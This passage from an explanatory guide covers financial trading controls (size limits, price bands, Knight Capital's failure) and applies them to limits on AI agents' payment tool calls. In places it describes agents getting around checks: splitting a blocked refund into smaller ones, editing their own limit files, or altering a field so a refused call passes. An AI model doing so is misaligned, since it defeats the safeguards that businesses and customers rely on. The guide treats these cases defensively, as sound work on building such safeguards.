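Limits can also weaken over time. The 15% price limit was an emergency measure that stayed in place for two years because nobody had given it an end date. A hard block also doesn't reliably restrict a person or agent who can raise it. In another Citigroup system, which sends price quotes to clients, traders changed the maximum size about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed. Of those changes, 31 were increases.

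A check can even stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021, Citigroup switched off some controls in its order router because CitiSmart already performed them. A software bug also disabled the router's control on duplicate orders. Because a disabled check sends no alerts, nobody noticed until May, when the router sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single stock. It generated 1,066,493 orders before staff stopped it.

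Citigroup had tested its controls one system at a time. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised the firm for never testing what happened further down the chain of systems when someone wrongly overrode a soft block. Such a test could start with an oversized order in a copy of the whole chain, with the price feed switched off.

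## Limits on size, value and running totals

In May 2022, Citigroup's hard block on each stock was set at about 12,000 times the average order its trader meant to send. Size limits are easy to program, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what to measure and how high to set the limit.

### Four measures of size

Trading firms measure an order in four main ways. In the table, q is the new order's quantity, and the capital letters are limits the firm chooses.

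| Limit | Refuses an order if | Outside data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum quantity | q > Q | None |
| Maximum notional value | q × price > V | A price |
| Share of average daily volume | q ÷ average daily volume > A | Recent trading volumes |
| Cumulative exposure | current position + open orders + q > E | The position and all open orders |

A quantity limit still works when every data feed is down. It catches many errors that add extra zeros, and it catches a dollar value typed as a number of shares if that number is above the limit. It misses any error that leaves the quantity looking ordinary, such as an order for the wrong company. One maximum can't suit every instrument, so FIA recommends different ones even for futures and options on the same underlying asset. It also recommends repeating the check whenever someone changes an existing order, because otherwise an order for 100 shares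 could pass and then be increased to 100,000.

A limit on notional value applies equally to cheap and expensive shares, but it needs a price, and Citigroup's check on the whole basket had none. It also misses errors that leave the value unchanged, as when Mizuho Securities swapped price and quantity in 2005.

Comparing an order with the stock's average daily volume shows whether the market can absorb it. An order for 50,000 shares is 1.5% of a day's trading in a stock that trades 3.3 million shares a day, but 63% in one that trades 79,000. This check protects the market better than it protects the trader, because it can miss a large typing error. Someone who wants 100 shares of the busier stock and types 10,000 is wrong by a factor of 100, yet the order is only 0.3% of daily volume. The check also doesn't work for a newly listed stock, which has no average yet. For a refund tool, the nearest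 equivalent is probably the shop's usual daily refund total. A single $4,500 refund stands out if the shop normally refunds $6,000 a day in total.

A limit on cumulative exposure catches small orders that add up to too much. Suppose a trader may hold at most 1,000 shares, already has 600, and has an open order, not yet filled, to buy 300 more. A new order for 200 passes a check that counts only the 600, but the trader will own 1,100 if both orders are filled. FIA therefore recommends counting open orders as well. *Pre-Trade Risk Management*, from the US derivatives exchange operator CME Group, describes such limits, set in contracts or in money, with optional alerts when a user reaches a chosen percentage of the limit.

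Without a running total, a slow error can go unnoticed. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) draws on interviews with more than 30 vendors, brokers, traders and exchange staff. One exchange could detect a runaway algorithm that moved the price, but not one that gradually built up a position. A position limit can also miss losses, because purchases and sales cancel out. A program that keeps buying high and selling low can lose money all day with a position close to zero. The Chicago Fed also suggests a limit on losses.

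### Legal requirements

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made such limits compulsory with Rule 15c3-5, published in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule, known as the Market Access Rule, covers brokers that can send orders for shares and other securities to an exchange, for themselves or for customers. It doesn't cover ordinary futures.

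According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. It must also reject orders that exceed "appropriate price or size parameters", either individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The rule applies whether a person types the order or a program generates it.

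The rule contains no figures. A broker must be able to show why it chose a threshold, how that threshold limits its losses and how it keeps the threshold under review. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker must be able to monitor them directly, and nobody else may adjust them. It can use software from an exchange or another independent company, but not from the customer whose orders the software checks. It may hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a broker and knows the end client better, but it must always keep control of the limits on size and credit.

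An AI agent is in much the same position as the customer. If an agent can edit the file that holds its refund limit, the limit is only as reliable as the agent's own judgement, which the limit is meant to check. The rule's treatment of software also suggests that an agent should not write the code that checks its own payments.

In the European Union and Britain, Article 15 of the European Commission's regulation on algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, requires firms to set limits on price, value, volume and messages, and to count every order towards those limits immediately. Firms must also block orders from a trader who lacks permission for that instrument, and switch off a strategy after a set number of automatic repetitions until a designated employee turns it back on.

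Article 15 also covers running totals. Firms must set market and credit limits based on factors including their capital, strategy and experience with algorithms, and must adjust those limits as prices and liquidity change. Where appropriate, they must control exposure for each client, instrument, trader and desk, and for the whole firm.

RTS 6 is more specific than the American rule because it requires separate limits on value and volume for every instrument. But under both rules, firms set the figures themselves. RTS 6 requires firms to stop orders of "uncommonly large" size, and a firm can formally meet that requirement with a limit that almost no order will reach.

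### How high firms set their limits

Merrill Lynch had limits of that kind. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so one order could equal 63 days of trading. Other limits were as high as 25 million shares, and Merrill cut those to 50,000 after the investigation began. Its erroneous orders disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. Merrill paid a $12.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

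Merrill's periodic reviews confirmed that its controls were in place and working as expected, but didn't assess whether such high thresholds could stop an error, according to *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a post on the law blog SEC Actions. The firm had plenty of warning, having made more than 200 requests in a little over three years to treat trades as clearly erroneous, according to Bats, NYSE and Nasdaq's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016).

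Tighter size limits alone would not have prevented every disruption. On 17 May 2013, with less than a minute of trading left, a Merrill trader entered an order to sell 400,000 shares of Anadarko Petroleum. The trader thought part of it was stuck and entered a second order for 150,000 shares with an aggressive selling method. The price fell from $90.24 to one cent. The first order was about 12% of the stock's average daily volume, and both together were about 16%, well below the 30% at which Citigroup's system later warned its traders. But 12% of a day's volume is about 47 minutes of average trading, and a limit based on the whole day doesn't account for how little time is left to fill the order.

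US brokers still make some of these mistakes. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the industry body that supervises them, describes brokers that set thresholds unreasonable for their business or can't document why they chose a number. Some don't make sure that a temporarily raised limit returns to its old value, and others leave certain types of order out of their checks. FINRA recommends testing whether the limits would stop realistic errors, such as a large order in a thinly traded or high-priced security.

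The crash that followed Citigroup's order led the EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), to review pre-trade controls across the bloc in 2024. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built such controls into their trading, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". It gives no figures for how high the firms set their limits, so it doesn't show how common Merrill's problem is.

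The briefing isn't binding, but it describes how a firm should set its limits. Traders, risk managers and compliance staff should choose them together and document their method with quantitative data. They should consider the instrument's price, liquidity and volatility, the firm's risk tolerance, and any AI-generated trading signals. ESMA expects firms to check every order, however small, and not to rely only on the exchange's limits. Firms should also count how often each limit triggers. That count would have been useful at Merrill, because a limit that never triggers may be too high.

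Britain's regulator, the FCA, reached a more favourable conclusion about a smaller group of ten firms that trade with their own money. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten, and most had adjusted them to the type of algorithm and the kind of asset. The result may not extend to banks. Jakubowski's *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (November 2026) reported that the FCA had told wholesale banks to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls after failures that led to unintended trading positions.

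### How many errors a limit catches

A simple model gives an idea of what a well-chosen limit can do, though it uses an assumed distribution of payments rather than records of real ones.

The model works with logarithms to base 10, in which multiplying an amount by ten adds 1. It assumes that the logarithms of legitimate amounts follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation s. If the median refund is $45 and s is 0.5, about two-thirds of refunds are between $14 and $142. The limit is k standard deviations above the median:

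limit = median × 10<sup>ks</sup>

Φ(k) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below that point. The legitimate amounts above it are false alarms:

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(k)

Now suppose an error multiplies the correct amount by 10<sup>m</sup>, so m is 1 for a tenfold error and 2 for a hundredfold one. This adds m to the logarithm, which is m/s standard deviations. The wrong amount exceeds the limit if the correct one was more than k − m/s standard deviations above the median:

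share of errors caught = 1 − Φ(k − m/s)

| s | k | Limit as a multiple of the median | False alarms | Tenfold errors caught | Hundredfold errors caught | Thousandfold errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 32 | 0.13% | 16% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 2.3% | 50% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 5.6 | 0.13% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With the settings in the top row, the shop's limit is about $1,423. It stops a $45 refund that has become $4,500, but not one that has become $450. Lowering k to 2 reduces the limit to $450 and catches half of all tenfold errors, but it refuses one legitimate refund in 44, up from one in 740. Halving s instead catches 84% of tenfold errors, with no more false alarms than the top-row settings.

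The formula also shows that if a limit is 500 times higher, an error must be 500 times larger to have the same chance of detection. Merrill's limits of 25 million shares were 500 times as large as the ones that replaced them.

Unit errors are often too small for this kind of check to catch. A weight in pounds entered as kilograms is too high by a factor of about 2.2, so m is only about 0.34. With k at 3, the limit catches 1% of such errors if s is 0.5 and 5% if s is 0.25.

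A limit is more likely to catch a repeated error than a single one. If an agent misunderstands the unit and makes every refund ten times too large, the limit in the top row stops only 16% of the calls but has an 82% chance of stopping at least one of the first ten. This helps only if someone treats that refusal as a sign that the earlier refunds may be wrong too.

Real payments won't fit the curve exactly. At a shop with three products, refunds cluster around three prices, and most businesses make a few payments far larger than the rest. Those large payments would push the false-alarm rate above 0.13%, so before relying on the formula, a developer should count how many past payments the proposed limit would have refused.

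### Separate limits for each user, tool or payee

A developer can't make customers more predictable, but can avoid mixing different kinds of payment under one limit. When several groups share a limit, the total spread includes the differences between the groups:

(total s)² = (s within a group)² + (s between groups)²

If s is 0.25 within each group and 0.43 between groups, the total is 0.5. A single limit for all groups has to allow for the full 0.5, whereas a separate limit for each group only has to allow for 0.25.

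Suppose the shop sells lamps, with a median refund of $45, and office furniture, with a median refund of $900. Both have an s of 0.25. A global limit of $1,423 would allow a lamp refund 30 times too large and block about a fifth of legitimate furniture refunds. With k at 3, separate limits would be $253 for lamps and about $5,060 for furniture. Each would block one legitimate refund in 740 and catch 84% of tenfold errors.

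The gain is even larger for payments that hardly vary. If an employee's monthly salary payment has an s of 0.05, the limit is 1.4 times the median and catches 99.9% of payments that are double the correct amount, which no global limit on an agent's spending could do.

Separate limits don't help if the groups are alike, and they can make things worse if the agent chooses the group. For example, an agent that labels a lamp as furniture gets the furniture limit. The application should determine the category from the order itself, as the broker does when it applies a customer's credit threshold.

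### Amounts that are too small

The check needs a floor to catch a refund of 45 cents instead of $45, and the same model can be used to set one. With a median of $45 and k at 3, the floor is $1.42 if s is 0.5 and $8.00 if s is 0.25, so either floor stops the 45-cent refund. Using both a floor and a maximum doubles the false alarm rate, to about one in 370.

Some trading platforms for AI agents already have a minimum order value, although not necessarily to catch errors. Agentic Trading's *Risk Controls*, the documentation for one such platform, lists a default minimum of $10 per order to avoid trades too small to be worth making.

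A floor is more useful for some tools than others. A refund tool may not need one, because a shop can usually correct an underpaid refund with a second payment, and some tiny refunds are legitimate, such as a few cents of overcharged tax. But an agent that sets a drug dose or a freezer's temperature can do as much harm with a number that is too low as with one that is too high.

### Splitting one large action into many small ones

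A limit on each action is easy to get around. If the shop caps refunds at $250 and an agent tries to send $1,000, it can send four refunds of $250 instead. An agent that is trying to be helpful may well do this after an error message tells it the maximum, without intending to evade the limit. Stripe limits the running total of refunds on each charge, but that wouldn't stop this agent if the customer had paid more than $1,000.

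Traders often split orders for good reasons, as Citigroup's algorithm did to sell its basket gradually. They call the original a parent order and the pieces child orders. ESMA expects firms to apply the limits to the parent order as well as the child orders, and to compare the running total of the child orders with the parent, in case a faulty program keeps sending more. It also says that traders should not be able to get past a hard block by splitting the blocked order.

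For an agent, the task is the parent and its tool calls are the children. If an employee or an earlier check has approved a refund of $45, the application can record that amount and subtract each payment from it. It would then reject a second $45 refund for the same lamp, even though the amount is normal.

A running total also has to include payments that haven't finished. Suppose an agent may send $2,000 a day. It has sent $1,200, another $600 is waiting for approval, and it now requests $500. If the application adds the request only to completed payments, it gets $1,700 and allows the payment, but the full commitment is $2,300. The same problem arises if an agent makes several calls at once and the application checks each against the same total. The application should reserve the money for one call before it checks the next.

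The period a limit covers also matters. If a $2,000 daily limit resets at midnight, an agent can spend $2,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $2,000 two minutes later. A limit on spending in any 24-hour period prevents this, but a task that lasts for weeks may also need a limit on its total spending.

A total is also incomplete if it covers only one agent or one tool. Agentic Trading doesn't add up exposure across a user's agents, so two agents can each put 10% of an account into bitcoin and create a 20% position. Its documentation leaves the user responsible for noticing this. By contrast, the SEC's staff says a broker with separate control systems for different exchanges has to coordinate them, and FINRA criticises firms that look at each system in isolation.

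### New tools without a history

Setting any of these limits requires knowing what a normal amount is. A new tool has no past payments, so a developer may leave the limit blank until some accumulate. FIA recommends that trading systems refuse orders for any instrument without a size limit. An agent's tools should likewise refuse a call when its limit is missing, rather than treat the amount as unlimited.

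Some of the ten trading firms in the FCA's review sent small pilot trades to the live market and examined them closely. Many gave an established algorithm the same scrutiny as a new one when it entered a new market. A developer could reasonably start the same way, with a low maximum based on the tool's purpose, such as the price of the most expensive lamp, and have a person review the first payments.

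Limits based on a short history are uncertain but still useful. In the model, if s is 0.25 and the developer estimates the median and s from only ten past payments, the limit will usually be between 3.6 and 8.7 times the true median, instead of 5.6. A limit of 3.6 times the median blocks about one legitimate payment in 80, and a limit of 8.7 times catches 59% of tenfold errors. Both are much tighter than a global limit of 32 times the median. For a payee with only one or two past payments, the limit for similar payees is safer.

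The history may also contain undetected errors, and a few enormous payments can inflate the estimate of s enough that the next one falls within the limit. Someone should check the largest past payments before using them to set a limit. If the software updates its limits automatically, an agent that slowly sends larger amounts will raise its own maximum, even though it can't edit the number directly.

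### The objection to limits on each action

Agentic Trading removed its maximum value per order. According to its documentation, that cap and one on trades per hour blocked legitimate trades because they reflected a style of trading and had little to do with whether the account could survive. The platform still limits each position and total exposure. The default for both limits is 25% of the account's value, and the default maximum is 50 orders a day. On this view, a cap on each order is redundant because no single order can take the account past the exposure limit.

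That argument is good for preventing ruin but weaker for catching errors. In a $10,000 account, the default exposure limit permits a position of $2,500. If the agent normally buys $100 at a time, an order ten or even twenty times too large still passes. The user can also set the limit far higher than the default.

The objection is strongest where legitimate amounts vary enormously. If s is 1, a limit with k at 3 is a thousand times the median and catches only 2% of tenfold errors and 16% of hundredfold ones. A lower limit would catch more errors but refuse many good trades. The amounts may vary this much for a trading agent that deliberately places a few very large bets, and the platform's choice is defensible for such an agent. In that case, a check against an independent figure, such as an approved plan or a price band, is more useful than a lower limit.

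Most refunds, invoices and salaries are more predictable than that, and a mistaken payment can't be resold the way mistakenly bought shares can. A cap on each action is therefore worth the occasional refusal. A developer can keep the cap low and send the rare large refund to a person for review, as RTS 6 allows for blocked orders. Merrill avoided refusals by setting its caps so high that they hardly ever applied, and then had to ask exchanges more than 200 times to treat its trades as errors.

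## Price bands and other checks against a reference value

A limit based on past amounts has to allow the largest legitimate amount. A check against a reference value can be much tighter because it compares the number with a separate figure for the same thing. If a share last traded at $25, an order to buy it at $251 is almost certainly a mistake, although plenty of shares cost $251.

### How a price band works

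Suppose a broker's software takes the last trade, at $25, as its reference price and uses a width of 5%. It calculates the two edges of the band:

25 × (1 − 0.05) = 23.75

25 × (1 + 0.05) = 26.25

The software refuses any incoming order whose price is outside these edges. If a trader means to bid $25.10 but types 251.0, the software refuses the order. It would accept 25.01, but that error is small. The check doesn't cover quantity, so it would also accept a bid at $25.10 for 100,000 shares when the trader meant 1,000.

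FIA recommends that trading firms run this test on automated orders before sending them. According to FIX Trading Community's *ValueCheckTypeCodeSet*, RTS 6 requires price collars (its term for these bands) that differ between instruments and apply both to each order and over a period of time. The check over time helps catch a faulty program that raises its price in small steps, each of which passes on its own.

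Exchanges use price bands too. CME Group's *Limits and Banding* describes one that rejects any bid that is more than a fixed amount above the last price, and any sell offer that is more than that amount below it. A bid far below the market passes, but it does no damage because nobody has to accept it.

A market order has no price to test, so CME Group limits the price at which it can trade. In the company's example, a market order to buy 100 contracts buys the 25 on offer at the best price, 150.00. The other 75 become a bid at 150.00 instead of buying the contracts offered at 150.25 and above.

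### Limit up-limit down

US stock exchanges share a system called limit up-limit down (LULD), which prevents trades outside a moving price band. The SEC approved it in 2012, after the "Flash Crash" of May 2010. The LULD Plan website and the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) give the current band widths.

| Previous closing price | S&P 500, Russell 1000 and selected funds | Other shares and funds |
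|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the day, the widths double for everything except the 10% group.

The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. It stays in place for at least 30 seconds and changes only if the new average is at least 1% away from the current one. For example, an S&P 500 share might have a reference of $25 and a band from $23.75 to $26.25. If the average rises to $25.20, the band stays where it is, because the change is only 0.8%. If the average reaches $25.40, the band becomes $24.13 to $26.67. If nobody trades for five minutes, the old reference stays in place.

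Real news can also push a price to the edge of its band. If buyers bid at the upper edge and their orders are still there after 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes. In 2025, shares and funds entered this 15-second wait 97,195 times, and 10,763 pauses followed, about 11% of that number. The counts don't separate mistakes from news, so they can't show how many errors the bands stopped.

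ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reported that on 6 December 2026 major US exchanges would begin trading from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Overnight trades through brokers and banks made up only 0.8% of total volume in the second quarter, so a five-minute average would often have no trades in it. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) instead approves a band that stays fixed all night.

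This band uses two reference prices, the official close and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m., because companies often publish news after the close. The lower edge is 20% below the lower price, and the upper edge is 20% above the higher one. If a share closes at $100 and rises to $110 by 7:45 p.m., its band runs from $80 to $132. For shares that close at $1 or more, each edge must also be at least $3 from its reference price, so a $2 share can trade at up to $5.

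### How bands fail

On 3 June 2024, price bands failed twice in one morning for Berkshire Hathaway's class A shares, then worth about $622,000 each. The Consolidated Tape Association, which publishes the bands for shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), had a problem with them between 9:30 and 10:27. It suspected that a new software release was the cause, according to The Stack (2024). At about 9:50, the price fell to around $185. A correct 10% band would have prevented any trade below about $560,000.

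NYSE halted trading in the shares for nearly two hours. Galik (2024), the head of the broker Interactive Brokers, writes in *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024* that many small investors then placed market orders. The last published price was still about $185, and they were presumably hoping to buy at that price. Trading resumed at $648,000, and 98 seconds later the price peaked at $741,971.

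A 10% band around the reopening price would have had an upper limit of $712,800. A trade at $741,971 passed, so the reference must have risen to at least $674,519. Just after a reopening, the reference average includes only the trades since then, so the inflated trades raised the limit applied to later ones. The same band around the earlier price of $622,000 would have had an upper limit of $684,200.

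The exchanges declined to cancel the high-priced trades because their prices were inside the published bands. Fortune (2024) reports that NYSE did cancel trades at or below $603,718.30. That cutoff is exactly 3% below $622,390, so NYSE probably measured those trades against a price from before the fault. The peak price was 19% above $622,390.

Galik proposes that, after a halt caused by an exchange's own systems, an exchange officer should include the last orderly price in the reference and phase it out over five to ten minutes. Interactive Brokers had asked the exchanges to cancel trades, so it had an interest in the argument. But the proposal would fix a real flaw, since a few bad trades can quickly dominate the average.

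An error can move CME Group's band as well, because a bid above the last trade can become the new "last price". If the last price is 100 and the width is 5, a faulty program can bid 105, then 110, then 115, and every bid passes. CME Group presents the moving band as an advantage because it doesn't lock up a market that is really rising or falling, but any reference value that adjusts quickly to real news will also adjust quickly to errors.

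A fixed reference value can become outdated. Suppose bad news cuts a share's value from $25 to $15 while its band stays between $23.75 and $26.25. The check then rejects sensible orders near $15 and accepts a bid at $25. This problem is common with options, which may go a long time without trading while the price of the underlying asset changes. CME Group's *GCC Price Banding* says the exchange can use a theoretical price calculated with a standard formula for options.

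An older reference also needs a wider band. If price changes in separate periods are independent, the typical total change grows with the square root of the elapsed time. A US trading day contains 78 five-minute periods, so a day-old price needs a band about nine times as wide as a five-minute-old price (√78 ≈ 8.8) to give the same rate of false alarms.

Widening a band lets more errors through. One of CME Group's published software tests uses a reference of 2,000 and a basic width of 975. With the width doubled, the band runs from 50 to 3,950, and the software rejects a bid at 3,975 and an offer to sell at 49. With the width tripled, it accepts both, even though 49 is about a fortieth of the reference price. These are test values, but CME Group sometimes relaxes or suspends its bands when prices are changing rapidly.

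### When the reference is missing

If a check can't get its reference value, the software must either refuse the action (fail closed) or skip the check. Refusing is usually safer because an outage can disable several safeguards at once, as the missing price feed did at Citigroup. FIA recommends that systems also block orders when data look wrong, while someone investigates. Its suggested tests include the time since the last update and the distance from an average price.

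The disadvantage is that the tool now depends on the data feed. A feed that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and the tool is down with it. If such feeds fail independently, a check that needs three of them is down for about 130 minutes a month, and a check that can use either of two is down for less than three seconds. Real feeds often share a supplier or a network, so a second one usually helps less than that.

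A rough calculation can show whether refusing is worth the delay. Suppose one refund in 1,000 is a hundred times too large, such as $4,500 instead of $45, and no other check stops it. Skipping the check then costs an average of $4.46 per refund, which is probably more than the cost of making a customer wait an hour. If only one refund in a million is wrong, the average loss is less than half a cent, and the delay may cost more. Few developers know their error rate that precisely, and it may well rise during an outage, so refusing is the better default for payments.

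Refusing every command when the reference value is missing can be the wrong default for equipment. If a freezer is warming up and its temperature sensor has failed, the contents may spoil if the tool refuses every command. The tool could instead accept only colder settings within a fixed range.

A tool can also keep running on a second-best reference when the best one is unavailable. Before trading opens, CME Group uses the previous settlement price until it can estimate an opening price, and it uses the last price once trading begins. An agent's tool could similarly fall back on an older reference if it records the age of each one and widens the band for older ones.

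### Refusing, moving or holding a number

Some software clamps out-of-range numbers, meaning it moves them to the nearest allowed value, as the Tokyo Stock Exchange did with J-Com's price. If the shop allows lamp refunds from $8 to $253, clamping changes any larger refund to $253 and any smaller one to $8.

| Correct refund | Amount in the call | Result if the tool refuses | Result if the tool clamps |
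|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | $4,500 | Nothing sent | $253 sent |
| $45 | $0.45 | Nothing sent | $8 sent |
| $300 | $300 | Nothing sent | $253 sent |

Clamping sends the wrong amount every time, and the amount looks normal. It can also hide a recurring fault. If the agent always enters dollars where the tool expects cents, customers who are owed $45, $100 and $200 all get $8, the lower limit, and the tool reports success each time. British rules don't let exchanges clamp orders. Better Regulation's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires that "an order is rejected once a limit is breached".

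Clamping is reasonable for an argument that doesn't need to be exact. If an agent asks for 500 search results and the tool returns 100, the change does little harm as long as the response includes the number actually used.

A system can also hold a request until it becomes acceptable. CME Group accepts some long-lasting orders outside the day's price limits but keeps them inactive. In its example, a trader bids 5600 when the day's minimum is 5612. The next day's minimum is 5412, so the order becomes active and trades. Holding an order suits a trader who meant to wait, but holding an agent's payment is risky because the agent may send a corrected one in the meantime. If the system later releases the original, the customer gets both.

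### Reference values without a market price

Most arguments in tool calls have no market price, but another record may show what the number should be.

For a refund, the customer's own message can serve as a reference value. Ordinary code can pick out the amounts with a currency sign and compare them with the amount in the call, after converting cents to dollars. If the customer wrote "$45.00", then 4500 matches and 450000 doesn't. The check needs no tolerance. It also catches an order number in the amount field, because order numbers have no currency sign. But the customer may be mistaken or dishonest, so a match only shows that the agent sent the amount the customer asked for.

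The shop's order record is better evidence of what the customer is owed. If it lists the lamp at $45, a check against that price catches an inflated claim as well as a scale error. A supplier's invoice is weaker evidence for a payment, because the supplier wrote it and may have made a mistake. A purchase order from before the delivery gives the buyer a separate figure to check against, although the check may have to allow for tax and shipping.

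For regular payments such as rent, a check can use the account's history as its reference, but a 10% band around last month's payment would also block the correct payment after a 12% rent increase.

For physical settings, a developer can use a fixed range, which needs no data feed and rarely goes out of date. Suppose a freezer should stay between −25 °C and −15 °C, and its manual recommends 0 °F (about −18 °C). If the agent sends 0 to a tool that takes Celsius, the range check catches the unit error. A fixed range is less useful for body weight. If a patient weighs 150 pounds and the agent enters 150 kilograms, the value would pass because some adults weigh that much. Comparing it with the patient's last recorded weight, 68 kilograms, would catch the error.

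### Identity checks between fields

Sometimes the values within a call must agree. For example, an order's value must equal its quantity times its price. The balance difference that Lobstar Wilde needed is a similar identity.

Suppose a trader wants to buy $5,000 worth of a stock that costs $50 a share, and the tool requires the dollar amount, the price and the number of shares. The table compares a size limit of $1 million, a price band from $45 to $55, and an identity check that allows a difference of 2%.

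| Order | Quantity | Price | Stated value | Quantity × price | Size limit | Price band | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | $50 | $5,000 | $5,000 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Value entered as quantity | 5,000 | $50 | $5,000 | $250,000 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Quantity and price swapped | 50 | $100 | $5,000 | $5,000 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Quantity and value both ten times too large | 1,000 | $50 | $50,000 | $50,000 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

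When someone enters the value as the quantity, the product of quantity and price is too large by a factor equal to the price, which is 50 here. The tolerance can therefore be wide enough to allow for rounding and small price changes. As the price approaches $1, the check gets weaker, but the error also gets smaller, and at exactly $1 an order for 5,000 shares is the same as an order for $5,000.

Only the price band catches the swap. If the quantity and the value are both ten times too large, they are still consistent with each other, and only a comparison with the $5,000 in the trader's instruction would catch the error.

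Identities can also reveal a misread decimal mark. A German invoice might list two chairs at 617 euros each and a total of "1.234", meaning 1,234 euros. If software reads that as slightly more than one euro, the total won't match the sum of the lines.

But the numbers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Suppose a drug's dose is 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A patient who weighs 68 kilograms, or 150 pounds, should get 340 milligrams. If the agent mistakes 150 pounds for 150 kilograms, it calculates 750 milligrams, and the identity still holds because 5 × 150 = 750.

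### References supplied by the model

A developer might try to get a second figure by adding an "expected amount" field for the model to fill in. If the model has misread the invoice, it will probably write the same wrong number in both fields. The share of calls in which an error gets through is:

share with a wrong amount × share of those in which the second field repeats the error

If a check compares the amount in a call with a second figure supplied by the model, and the model repeats a wrong amount 90% of the time, the check catches only a tenth of the errors. If ordinary code fetches the second figure from the order record instead, a match with a wrong amount would usually be a coincidence.

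A second field from the model can still catch a slip that affects only one of the two fields, such as an extra zero. But if a call is refused because the stated value of $5,000 doesn't equal 5,000 × $50, the agent may change the stated value to $250,000, and the next call will pass. To prevent this, the application should store the $5,000 from the trader's instruction and get the price from a market feed, so that the model can't change either.

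If the model chooses which record to look up, the code may fetch the wrong reference value. For example, if the agent picks another customer's order, worth $4,500, and requests a $4,500 refund, the two figures match, so the check passes. The application should identify the customer from the signed-in account and reject any order that belongs to someone else. The agent could still choose the wrong order from the right customer, such as the order for a desk instead of the one for the missing lamp.

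## Rate limits, kill switches and reversal

A $45 refund can pass a size limit, match the shop's order record and still do damage if a faulty program sends it 4,000 times. Catching this requires a control that monitors the whole stream of actions, and there must also be a way to stop them. The US broker Knight Capital had no working control of this kind in August 2012, when it lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on trades that averaged about 100 shares each.

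### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. Knight's order router, SMARS, received customers' parent orders and sent child orders to the exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The code also reused the flag, a yes-or-no field in each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

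A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders that reached that server started Power Peg.

Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and didn't retest the remaining Power Peg code, so nothing stopped the function once an order was complete. It turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per order. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the orders were complete, but SMARS didn't receive that information.

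Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. The next day, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that it had closed the whole position and lost about $440 million, slightly less than the regulator's later figure. The SEC (2013) reported that Knight paid another $12 million to settle the case, the first under the Market Access Rule.

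Several safeguards existed but could not stop an order, and others were missing altogether.

| Safeguard | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| 97 automatic emails before the opening, with the error "Power Peg disabled" | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them |
| $2 million limit on the account where the excess trades collected | Knight had not linked it to anything that could block orders |
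| Screen for monitoring positions | It showed no limits, sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy |
| Price limit of 9.5% from the market | It did not cover orders received before the opening, such as these 212 |
| Comparison of orders entering and leaving SMARS | Missing |
| Firm-wide capital limit that blocks orders | Missing |
| Procedure for disconnecting a faulty system | Missing |

An automatic block at the $2 million limit could have taken effect within roughly the first second, because the unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second.

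Knight's technicians had no procedure to follow, so they tried to find the fault while SMARS was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Power Peg was still on those servers too, so more customer orders activated it.

Knight had controls against erroneous orders, but these checked orders before they reached SMARS, where the fault was. A check has to come after the last step that can change or multiply an action. If an agent's calls pass a checking layer and then go through a separate program that resends failed requests, a bug in that program can turn one approved refund into hundreds without another check.

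Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks went on using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only that system and not asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Limits on message rates

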